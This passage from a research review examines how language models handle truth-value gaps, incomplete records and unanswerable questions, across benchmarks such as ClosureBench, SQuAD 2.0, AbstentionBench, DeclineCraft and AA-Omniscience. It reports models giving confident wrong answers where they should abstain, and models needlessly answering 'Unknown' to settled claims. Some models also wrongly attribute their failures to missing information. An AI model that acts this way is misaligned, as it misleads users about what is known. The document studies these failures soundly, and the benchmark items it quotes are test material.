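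The 92% figure needs some caution. The researchers note that the prompt asked whether all, some or none of the members had the property, which may have put the word "all" into the explanations. They also note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In addition, once a model has replaced "the cows" with "all the cows", "False" is the right answer for the new sentence, so the mistake may lie in the paraphrase rather than in the step from "not true" to "false".

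Stating the rule in the prompt helped only one model much. The prompt explained that if some patients improved and some did not, both plain sentences are neither true nor false. Yi-1.5 then judged both sentences "Neither" in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. Across the other six models, the average fell from 5% to 3%. Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. The researchers suggest that some models retained only the part of the rule that says neither sentence is true.

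Step-by-step reasoning made this problem worse. The share of scenarios in which models answered "Neither" to both sentences fell to 1%, and the share in which they called both false rose from 38% to 55%. Asking models to list the members one by one raised the share of double "Neither" answers to 14%, but it also caused mistakes on easy items. Llama 3.1's accuracy on groups whose members were all alike dropped from 100% to 79%.

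### Is "False" wrong here?

The answer depends partly on how people use such sentences. In *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity in Plural Definite Descriptions*, Tieu, Križ and Chemla (2019) showed 22 French-speaking adults pictures of mixed groups, such as two red hearts and two yellow ones, and asked them to answer yes or no to sentences about the pictures. Sixteen rejected both "The hearts are red" and "The hearts are not red". The other six accepted the negative sentence, as if it meant "Not all the hearts are red".

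If the seven models could answer only yes or no, they would look much like these adults, since they called neither sentence true in 79% of scenarios. The models and adults differ when there is a third option. In an earlier experiment by Križ and Chemla, summarised by Tieu and colleagues, adults often judged the plain sentences neither completely true nor completely false, but judged the "all" versions completely false. Nakshbandi and colleagues report no human answers to their items, so it is unclear how often people would choose "Neither" on this test.

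Linguists also disagree about what the sentences mean. Tieu and colleagues describe three theories, which have different consequences for a mixed group:

| Theory | "The hearts are red" | "The hearts are not red" |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences presuppose that the hearts are all alike | Neither | Neither |
| "The hearts" can mean "some" or "all", and the sentence has a truth value only if both readings agree | Neither | Neither |
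| "The hearts" literally means "some of the hearts", and listeners strengthen it to "all" | Literally true, but misleading | False |

The last theory treats the strengthening as a scalar implicature, the kind of inference that leads people from "some of the hearts are red" to "not all of them are". Under negation, only the literal meaning remains, so "the hearts are not red" means that no hearts are red, which is false if two of them are. If this theory is correct, the answer key is wrong, and the models are right when they answer "False" to negated sentences, as they do 84% of the time.

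Tieu and colleagues tested the implicature theory on children aged four and five. The theory predicts that children reject both plain sentences only once they can infer "not all" from "some". In their first experiment, 16 of 24 children rejected both sentences, but six of those 16 did not make this inference. The researchers take this as evidence against the theory, at least as an account of how adults understand such sentences. On the presupposition theory, Bernard argues from the behaviour of questions that homogeneity and presupposition both involve truth-value gaps but follow different rules in conversation. The dispute doesn't affect the answer key, because the implicature and presupposition theories both give "Neither" for mixed groups.

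Someone who rejects truth-value gaps could read one sentence as meaning that every heart is red and the other as meaning that none is. Both sentences would then be false, which was the most common pattern in four of the models. But this reading makes "the hearts are red" equivalent to "all the hearts are red", and the adults in Križ and Chemla's experiment treated those differently.

People also allow for exceptions in everyday speech, as when they say "the audience laughed" even if a few members didn't. The models showed some of the same tolerance, accepting the positive sentence in 25% of cases when all but one member had the property, compared with 9% when about half did.

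"False" is therefore a debatable answer to either sentence. It would be a clearer mistake to conclude from "False" for "The patients improved" that "The patients didn't improve" is true. That conclusion is wrong on all three theories and on the view that there are no gaps. A program that swaps True and False to label a negated claim would make this mistake automatically, even if every label it started from were defensible. For a doctor reading a trial summary, "three of the five patients improved" is better than any of the three labels.

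### When the record doesn't mention something

When a record is missing, it is also unclear whether "not shown to be true" means "not true". ClosureBench, which Belardinelli and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether models follow an explicit instruction about this. In one item, a software service may go into use if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. Service F has passed its unit tests, but the record doesn't mention approval. The model has to say whether Service F may go into use. The correct answer is "unknown" if the record is described in the prompt as open, and "false" if it is described as complete, either overall or about which services may go into use.

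The benchmark has 320 such situations, each with three versions of the instruction. In 192 of them, the correct answer changes with the instruction, and a model gets credit only if it answers all three versions correctly. A program that ignored the instruction and always treated silence as "unknown" would get 70% of the benchmark's 960 items right but score 0% on these 192 situations.

The table shows the share of those situations in which each model got all three answers right. The last two columns give accuracy when the record is complete about only some matters.

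| Model | All three answers right | Record covers the point, answer is False | Record leaves the point open, answer is Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 18% | 5% | 52% |
| Mistral Small | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 78% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium never gave a definite answer on a point that the record left open. On partly complete records they made the opposite mistake, often answering "unknown" when the instruction made the answer false. Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the items are clear.

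In another version of the test, models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. Every model except Maverick asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the complete record already justified a denial. Models also sometimes abandoned a conclusion they had already reached. In one set of conversations, they were first told that everything was complete, then that only part of it was. That part still covered the point in question, but Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases and Mistral Small in 79%.

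The direction of the error can change with the set-up. When Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between a complete source and a partial one, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated information missing from the partial source as a negative answer 30% of the time. It had never made this mistake with partly complete records in the basic test. Mistral Small mostly made the opposite error, failing to draw the negative conclusion from the complete source in 77% of cases.

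ClosureBench states what is complete, but most real documents don't. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer completeness from a description of the source. In one example, the model is asked whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Two versions use the same question and three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the answer is no. In the other they come from a "highlights digest", so the answer is unknown.

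There are 2,500 such pairs. The table shows the results for four of the prompts. In each cell, the first number is the share of incomplete sources for which the model wrongly answered "no", and the second is the share of complete sources for which it wrongly answered "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen 3.5 9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
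| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule and "if uncertain, answer unknown" | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |

Without the rule, all three models answered "no" too readily. The rule and step-by-step reasoning together improved each model's overall accuracy, unlike in the test with plural sentences. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when uncertain halved its unjustified "no" answers compared with the rule alone, but more than doubled its incorrect "unknown" answers.

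The averages combine very different results. When the text stated explicitly whether the list was complete, models with the rule and step-by-step reasoning got both halves of a pair right 95% to 100% of the time. When they had to infer it from a phrase such as "master index" or "highlights digest", they did so only 6% to 15% of the time. They usually classified the complete sources correctly, but they also treated most of the partial ones as complete. Min and colleagues also asked the models to describe what the source covered before giving a verdict. In the wrong responses, the first mistake was most often in that description.

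This may explain why the two benchmarks mostly found opposite errors. ClosureBench specified which information was complete, but several models still didn't answer "false" when this allowed them to. Min and colleagues often left the models to judge completeness themselves, and the models assumed it too easily. But the studies also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Real documents produced the same mixture. Min and colleagues took paper titles from conference proceedings and asked the models whether any title in two collections contained a given phrase. With only the rule in the prompt, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even when it had the complete lists. Gemma answered "no" almost every time, including for every incomplete list. With step-by-step reasoning added, both models did well on complete lists and on lists that covered only one of the two collections.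 But when the list was a partial selection from both, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 67% of the time, Claude Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%.

### A rule for automated fact-checkers

The same confusion can distort research that uses one model to grade another. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and used a smaller model to check a sample of the claims. Their prompt forbids the checker to treat a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. They explain that without this rule, the checker would inflate the number of false claims and blur the difference between gaps in the evidence and factual errors.

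For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the checker found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% impossible to settle from the evidence. Counting every unsettled claim as refuted would have raised the reported share of false claims from 1.2% to 31.7%.

Even with the rule and three worked examples in the prompt, the checker sometimes labelled a claim "refuted" when the evidence just didn't mention it. Saeed and Razniewski added a program that looked for phrases such as "does not mention" in the explanations of "refuted" verdicts and changed those verdicts to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the original "refuted" verdicts. In a sample of claims checked against Wikipedia, a human annotator agreed with 31 of 33 "insufficient" verdicts but only 27 of 33 "refuted" ones. "Refuted" was also the least reliable label for claims checked against other websites.

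The rule can give the wrong answer when a source is complete. Suppose the evidence is a full list of a football club's managers, and the claim names someone who isn't on it. The list refutes the claim, even though it contains no statement that this person never managed the club. A checker that followed the rule strictly would answer "insufficient", which is a false unknown.

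## Unanswerable questions when no third option is offered

A three-way test lists "Unknown" or an equivalent among the possible answers, but most real questions come without such a list. Someone who asks "Which cabin is Carla in?" expects a number, and a model that has only the ferry premises must say without being prompted that it can't give one.

Asking for Carla's cabin number is harder for a model than asking it to pick a label, because the question assumes that she is aboard and has a cabin. The model has to challenge that assumption as well as read the premises. A model that picks at random among three labels will answer "cannot be determined" a third of the time, but one that makes up a cabin number never will. *Abstain-R1* (2026) removed the "I don't know" option from a multiple-choice test because every question has an answer when that option is listed. Many prompts fall between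 these extremes, telling the model how to decline without listing "cannot be determined" beside other answers.

### Questions written to look answerable

Early reading-comprehension tests mostly asked questions that the accompanying paragraph answered, so a system could pick the words that best fitted the question without checking whether they answered it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to one such test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), to create SQuAD 2.0.

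Paid workers wrote questions meant to be unanswerable while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph and existing questions about it. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. One paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader may offer the Bald Eagle Protection Act. In a sample of 100 of these questions, 21 swapped a name, number or date for another, 20 used a word with the opposite meaning, and seven turned out to be answerable.

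The best system of the time scored 85.8 F1 on the original dataset and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns none, so a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. Systems did much better when a program had generated the unanswerable questions, such as by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, by both people and systems, exactly matched the answer that a worker had marked as plausible.

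These early systems had a kind of third option. They learned from unanswerable examples to estimate the probability that a question had no answer, and they abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold the researchers had tuned. By June 2021, the top entry on SQuAD's official leaderboard had reached 93.2, above the human score.

General-purpose chatbots did much worse at first. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) cites an earlier test by Bahak and colleagues in which ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) matched a reference answer exactly on 44% of the original SQuAD questions but only 18% of those in SQuAD 2.0. Bahak and colleagues attributed the drop to ChatGPT answering unanswerable questions.

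Sekharan and colleagues then tested newer models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, 5,010 of them unanswerable. The models could return an empty pair of brackets if the passage supported no answer. Treating each abstention as a third verdict, their counts give these rates:

| Model | Abstentions | Correct among them | Recall | Precision | Production ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4,749 | 4,584 | 91% | 97% | 0.95 |
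| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,617 | 4,446 | 89% | 96% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3,683 | 3,563 | 71% | 97% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3,130 | 3,018 | 60% | 96% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,559 | 2,452 | 49% | 96% | 0.51 |

All five models have nearly the same precision, so they differ almost entirely in how often they abstain. When Llama 3 8B abstained, it was as reliable as Claude, but it answered half of the questions it should have declined.

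The two leading models may have little room to improve on this test. Sekharan and colleagues showed their answers to "unanswerable" questions to another model, GPT-6 Luna, without the benchmark's labels. It accepted 90% of Claude's 426 answers and 92% of Gemini's 564 as complete and supported by the passage. If 7% of the unanswerable questions are mislabelled, as in the 2018 sample, about 350 of the 5,010 have a legitimate answer, which could account for most of Claude's apparent errors. But a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and GPT-6 Luna may have been misled by the same decoys as the models it was judging. Sekharan and colleagues do not treat its approval as proof that the labels are wrong.

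Smaller models can learn to abstain on unanswerable questions. After one pass through 87,000 training questions from SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3 8B answered 12% of the unanswerable ones, down from 51%. Llama 3.3 70B went from 29% to 5%, and gpt-oss-20b from 40% to 6%. Some of this gain may come from learning the phrasing of the paid workers who wrote the dataset's unanswerable questions, which would not help with questions from anyone else.

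### Six reasons not to answer

SQuAD 2.0 covers only one reason for abstaining, that the paragraph lacks the answer, while AbstentionBench covers six. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, which they chose after examining each of 82 shortlisted from the research literature. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones included to detect models that always abstain.

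The researchers made three of the datasets from well-known math and science tests. They paired each suitable problem with a copy that left out everything before the final question. A word problem about a shopper, for example, might become "How much change does she get?" *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a finer version of this method, with puzzles whose solvable and unsolvable versions differ by a single example. Such pairs show whether a model responds to the missing information or only to the style of the question.

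The table lists the six scenarios, with the recall of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Scenario | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | 53% |
| Stale | What is the current audience score of a TV show's latest season? | 95% |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted answer | 73% |
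| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's details | 69% |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

The judge that decides whether each reply is an abstention is also Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy is 88%. In the hand-annotated sample, it detected 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it counted as abstentions were correctly classified. Two larger judges were about as accurate overall but missed more abstentions. The judge's instructions define abstention broadly, including replies that ask for clarification, correct a mistaken assumption or give a separate answer for each reading of an ambiguous question. The judge also sees the benchmark's label for whether abstention is correct, which could bias its decision towards that label, although it is told that the label may be wrong.

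Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2024. They focus on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, meaning the models rarely abstained when they should have answered. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71%, and GPT-4o had 69%. Recall for reasoning models was on average 24% lower than for the models they were built from.

Results vary widely around the averages. Some models were nearly perfect on a set of "known unknowns", which asks about future events and unsolved problems, while recall fell almost to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions without the patient's details. The wording probably explains much of this. The date in a question about the 2050 Olympics makes it clear that nobody can answer it. A medical exam question still looks like an exam question without the patient's details, and MediQ supplies a list of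 diagnoses or treatments to choose from. Even so, MediQ is closer to the cases that matter in practice, where a question looks routine but one necessary fact is missing.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. In the Llama 3.1 series, average recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. These differences are small given that the judge errs on one reply in eight. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain more either. Models that solved more of the complete mathematics problems abstained more often on the incomplete ones, but on questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less.

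Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the user's question. It tells the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence is insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. When a question lists possible answers, the prompt tells the model to choose one only if there is enough information.

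The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. It contains no information about specific questions, so in some of the original failures the model could have identified the problem but answered anyway. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers adapted the prompt and the judge's instructions from the same earlier paper, and the two describe much the same behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues call the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes how models reason about uncertainty.

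Researchers still use the benchmark but don't always score it the same way. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sampled 8,220 of its prompts, 3,678 of them unanswerable. The paper's specially trained model abstains with a fixed phrase, "I don't know", so a program can detect abstention by exact match, without a judge. This avoids the judge's mistakes but makes the scores hard to compare with those of a model that got credit for asking a clarifying question.

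### When the search results fall short

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The passages may be on topic without containing the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient context for a question if they contain enough information to give a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

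This standard is looser than entailment, since the train journey makes France practically certain but does not prove that Ali lives there. A passage that clearly states the wrong country is also sufficient, so a rater can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, and Joren and colleagues used it to sort the questions in three datasets. In one of them, the passages were insufficient for 55% of the questions.

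Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no passages but on only 19% when it had them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the passages answer many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues found that the larger models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. They suggest that having any context makes a model more confident. Claude abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini when the passages were insufficient, and also got fewer answers right.

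Models can answer correctly even when the passages are insufficient. The larger models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions, depending on the model and dataset. Sometimes they could answer without the passage. In other cases the passage supplied one of the facts needed and the model supplied the rest from its training, or the question was yes-or-no and a guess had an even chance of being right. Requiring the model to abstain whenever the passages were insufficient would lose all these correct answers, including the lucky guesses.

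Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, and withheld the answers that the combined score rated as risky. Among the remaining answers, the share of correct ones rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well. The trained models often gave more correct answers but still made up answers more often than they abstained.

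To keep models from answering from memory, researchers need questions about things that happened after the models were trained. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses questions about the video game *Minecraft*, whose makers keep adding items. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concerned things that the wiki documented only later, such as the number of armour points that copper horse armour gives. For that question, the retrieved pages are on topic, since they describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but they don't contain the answer, which is 4.

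Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them with step-by-step thinking both on and off. The table shows the averages.

| Retrieval | Unanswerable questions: model admits it doesn't know | Answerable questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 24% |
| One search, five passages | 56% | 69% |
| Up to two further searches if the model wants them | 46% | 69% |

One search greatly increased abstention here, but giving models passages reduced it in tests by Joren and colleagues. The figures aren't directly comparable because Joren and colleagues also counted abstentions on answerable questions. The wiki pages may also make it easier to see that something doesn't exist, as when a list of four kinds of horse armour doesn't include copper. Further searching undid part of the benefit. For example, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur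 Cube, but after more searching it found a page about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and either model size or release date, although larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

This result depends on how Thakur and colleagues scored one kind of reply. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points. The model inferred "false" from "not shown to be true", since it had no grounds for assuming that its list of items was complete. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of reply a premise denial and count it as a failure to abstain, while the judge in AbstentionBench would probably have accepted the first half as correcting a false premise. Recent model families such as Qwen3.5 denied premises often, and the result for release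 date changed when Thakur and colleagues counted these replies as abstentions.

Step-by-step thinking encouraged such denials. When the models had no passages, turning thinking on significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models, by 14 points on average, and significantly increased it in none. The prompt didn't warn the models that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether a warning would help.

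### Questions that a better-informed model could answer

A model trained a year later could state how many armour points copper horse armour has, but no amount of training would let a model work out which cabin is Carla's, because the premises about the ferry don't determine it.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions have answers, so abstaining on this test means only that the model doesn't know the answer, not that the question is open. The table compares this test with the others.

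| Test | Why the model may be unable to answer | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | The paragraph lacks the answer | Nobody who relies on the paragraph alone |
| AbstentionBench, answer unknown | There is no established answer | Nobody |
| AbstentionBench, underspecified context or intent | A necessary detail is missing | Nobody, until someone supplies it |
| AbstentionBench, stale | The answer changed after training | Anyone with current information |
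| Insufficient passages in the tests by Joren and colleagues | The passages lack the answer | Anyone who knows what they leave out |
| DeclineCraft | The game added the item after the wiki snapshot and, for most models, after training | Anyone with newer documentation |
| AA-Omniscience | The model never learned the answer or can't recall it | Anyone who knows it |

A model can do well on one kind of unanswerable question and badly on another. It can decline the question about the 1937 treaty only by comparing it with the paragraph it was given, whereas an obscure point of law requires it to judge the limits of its own memory, and the text of the question may give no clue.

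AA-Omniscience is also unusual in penalising wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that produces the benchmark, argued at its launch that tests without such a penalty encourage models to attempt every question. All but three of the models it had tested by then were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A revised version from October 2026 drops questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Refusals are not penalised. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partly correct answers.

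Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although Claude answers the most questions correctly, 68%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the description suggests, these figures imply the rest:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
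| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but when it lacks the answer it usually gives a wrong one, while Gemini usually declines. Another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. The best models of late 2026 can therefore be very good at declining when they lack an answer, but greater knowledge doesn't automatically bring this ability. According to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*, the company's overall index gives accuracy on this test twice as much weight as avoiding hallucinations.

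*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows how easily models confuse the two kinds of abstention. It tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. Abstention should have risen sharply, but it rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

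The models differed far more in their general readiness to abstain. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Astra's rate rose to 74% when the correct option was removed. If both versions of each question occur equally often, 54% of Astra's abstentions fall on questions without a correct option, compared with 50% for random abstention. Many of its other abstentions may still reflect real uncertainty, because a model without the relevant scientific knowledge can't determine whether the right answer is listed.

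## When models choose "Unknown" too often

Some models often abstain even when a definite answer is available, as they did on the Arctic science questions and the AVeriTeC claims. Researchers can study this error directly by taking claims that are definitely true or false, adding "Unknown" to the possible answers, and counting how often models choose it.

Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *WAKENLLM* that older models could correct some of their mistaken "Unknown" answers when prompted to think again. The current version of the paper, retitled *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* (2026), reports ten experiments on newer models.

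### Adding "Unknown" to settled claims

The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, three of their makers' cheaper commercial models. Each model judged 500 claims from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, a set of machine-made logic puzzles with deliberately strange sentences. Half the claims were true and half false. One prompt asked whether the claim was true or false. A second prompt also mentioned that the claim might be undetermined, and added "Unknown" (for FOLIO, "Uncertain") to the list of answers.

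When the models could also answer "Unknown", they did so for 34.5% of the claims, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. Every claim had a definite label, so all of these answers were false unknowns. The rate was 39% to 69% on FLD, depending on the model, and 15% to 22% on FOLIO. In the older FOLIO results, GPT-4o answered "Uncertain" to 8% of the claims labeled true or false.

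In one FLD puzzle, a chain of five facts proves that "Kendra is presidential". GPT-5.4-nano found the chain when it had to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "Unknown", it looked for the sentence "that greenbottle is a thirstiness", an intermediate step in the proof. It didn't find that sentence and answered "Unknown", although other facts implied it.

The result was very different when Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-option questions. They used 500 questions from each of four tests, covering school science, general knowledge, medicine and logical reasoning. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any test. Not all the questions were easy, since the models got only 51% to 73% of the logical reasoning questions right without the extra option.

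Ling and colleagues attribute this contrast to the type of question, but they didn't test any set of questions in both forms, so the subject matter differed too. When they kept the logic puzzles and only relabelled the answers A, B and C, the abstention rate changed by at most 6.3 points, so the multiple-choice layout doesn't explain the contrast. A more likely reason is that "undetermined" is a normal answer when judging whether a claim follows from premises, while "Unknown" is an odd answer to an exam question, which almost always has its answer among the options.

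Ling and colleagues also renamed the third option. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Replacing it with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and by 6.2 at most. They conclude that models abstain because there is an extra option, whatever that option means.

The experiment doesn't show that the third option's meaning is irrelevant, because the instruction still asked whether the claim was "true, false, or undetermined". With "True" and "False" already on the list, "Cerulean" was the only option left for an undetermined claim, and the models evidently matched it to "undetermined". The researchers would also have had to remove that word from the instruction.

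### How many of these claims could the models have solved?

In the next experiment, the researchers continued each conversation that had ended in "Unknown". They told the model that the question could be reasoned out and that it must now choose "True" or "False". The models got 66% of these claims right.

Guessing alone would get about 50%. Ling and colleagues correct for this by supposing that a model can solve a share k of the claims and guesses on the rest:

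0.66 = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 0.32

By this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the claims on which they had abstained, or 11% of all claims in the experiment. They did no better than chance on the other two thirds, so "I can't tell" would have been an honest answer for those.

Even the figure of one third may overstate what the models could do at first, because they had a second attempt and the added information that each claim was either provable or refutable. With that information, a failed search for a proof can count as evidence that the claim is false. The correction also assumes that guesses are right half the time. True and false claims were equally common overall, but they may not have been among the claims for which the models answered "Unknown".

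The same correction changes how to interpret two results that the paper presents as strong evidence of unwarranted abstention. On FLD, GPT-5.4-nano abstained on more claims than it had answered correctly without the "Unknown" option, and DeepSeek abstained on 42% of claims although it had answered 78% correctly without the option. But a model that guesses on every claim would score 50%, so accuracy without the option includes lucky guesses, which the middle columns of this table remove.

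| Model on FLD | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Could solve | Could not solve | Answered "Unknown" when it was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 24% | 76% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 57% | 43% | 42.4% |

Both models abstained about as often as they lacked a solution. They didn't necessarily abstain on the claims they couldn't solve, but GPT-5.4-nano seems to have come close to doing so. When it had to answer the claims it had abstained on, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The highest accuracy on such claims across the six combinations of model and dataset was 83.4%, which would mean that the model could have solved about two thirds of the claims it declined.

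Guessing also accounts for most of the lost accuracy. If the models had been guessing in the two-option version on every claim where they later abstained, they would still have got half of those claims right. Adding "Unknown" would then have lowered accuracy by half of 34.5 points, or about 17, compared with the observed drop of 19.8.

The question in the prompt is whether the facts settle the claim. If they do, "Unknown" is wrong even when the model honestly can't work out the answer. Ling and colleagues tested whether models distinguish their own inability from missing information. After each "Unknown", they asked the model whether the question had been too difficult for it or the information was insufficient for any answer. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. According to the datasets' labels, that choice was wrong every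 time.

This result is more worrying than the abstention rate, since a user who reads "the information is insufficient" may look for evidence they already have. It does not show that the models had the answer and misreported it. When a model misses a proof, the text it has to work from is much like the text when it correctly finds that no proof exists. The follow-up question also came after the model's own reasoning, which often ended by stating that the facts were insufficient, so choosing "too difficult" would have contradicted that conclusion.

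Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One FOLIO problem includes the premises "Jack is either an employee or a wage earner" and "Jack is either a human or a phone", and other premises imply that he is human. The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. If "either ... or" means that only one can be true, Jack is not a phone and the hypothesis is false, which is the dataset's label. If both can be true, Jack could be a human and an iPhone, and GPT-5.4-nano's answer of "Uncertain" is correct. Ling and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning supports "False" because it describes a situation in which Jack is not a phone. But one such situation shows only that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premises, which isn't enough to make it false.

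### What raises and lowers the rate

Models gave more false unknowns on harder claims. On FLD, the abstention rate rose with the number of steps in the shortest proof, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Difficulty doesn't fully explain the false unknowns, because the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps. But some models may fail at short proofs too, and the paper doesn't report rerun accuracy for those alone.

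Moving "Unknown" to the first or second place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2, which makes the choice of words more random, changed it by at most 7.4 points. When the researchers repeated the prompt three more times for each false unknown, the model gave the same answer all three times in about two thirds of cases. If the model had abstained at random, this would have happened in 8% of cases. Random noise is therefore a poor explanation, but difficulty remains a good one, because a claim that is too hard for a model once will usually be too hard again.

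To see where the habit comes from, Ling and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's open Gemma models at four sizes, from about 2 billion to 31 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the number of false unknowns. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points more abstention on settled claims. At the two larger sizes, tuning still improved accuracy, but the tuned and base models abstained at nearly the same rate.

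The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models choose "Unknown" too often and that the error is less common in larger models. The claim about tuning fits the small models better than the large ones. As size increased, tuned models chose "Unknown" less often and base models chose it more often, so a large base model chose it for settled claims about as often as its tuned version did. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only source of the error.

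The models could still tell open claims from settled ones to a considerable degree. On 300 open claims from each dataset, they answered "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the settled claims. With 500 settled claims for every 300 open ones, they gave "Unknown" about 1.43 times as often as it was correct (the production ratio). Their precision was about 60%, meaning that about two in five "Unknown" answers were given to settled claims.

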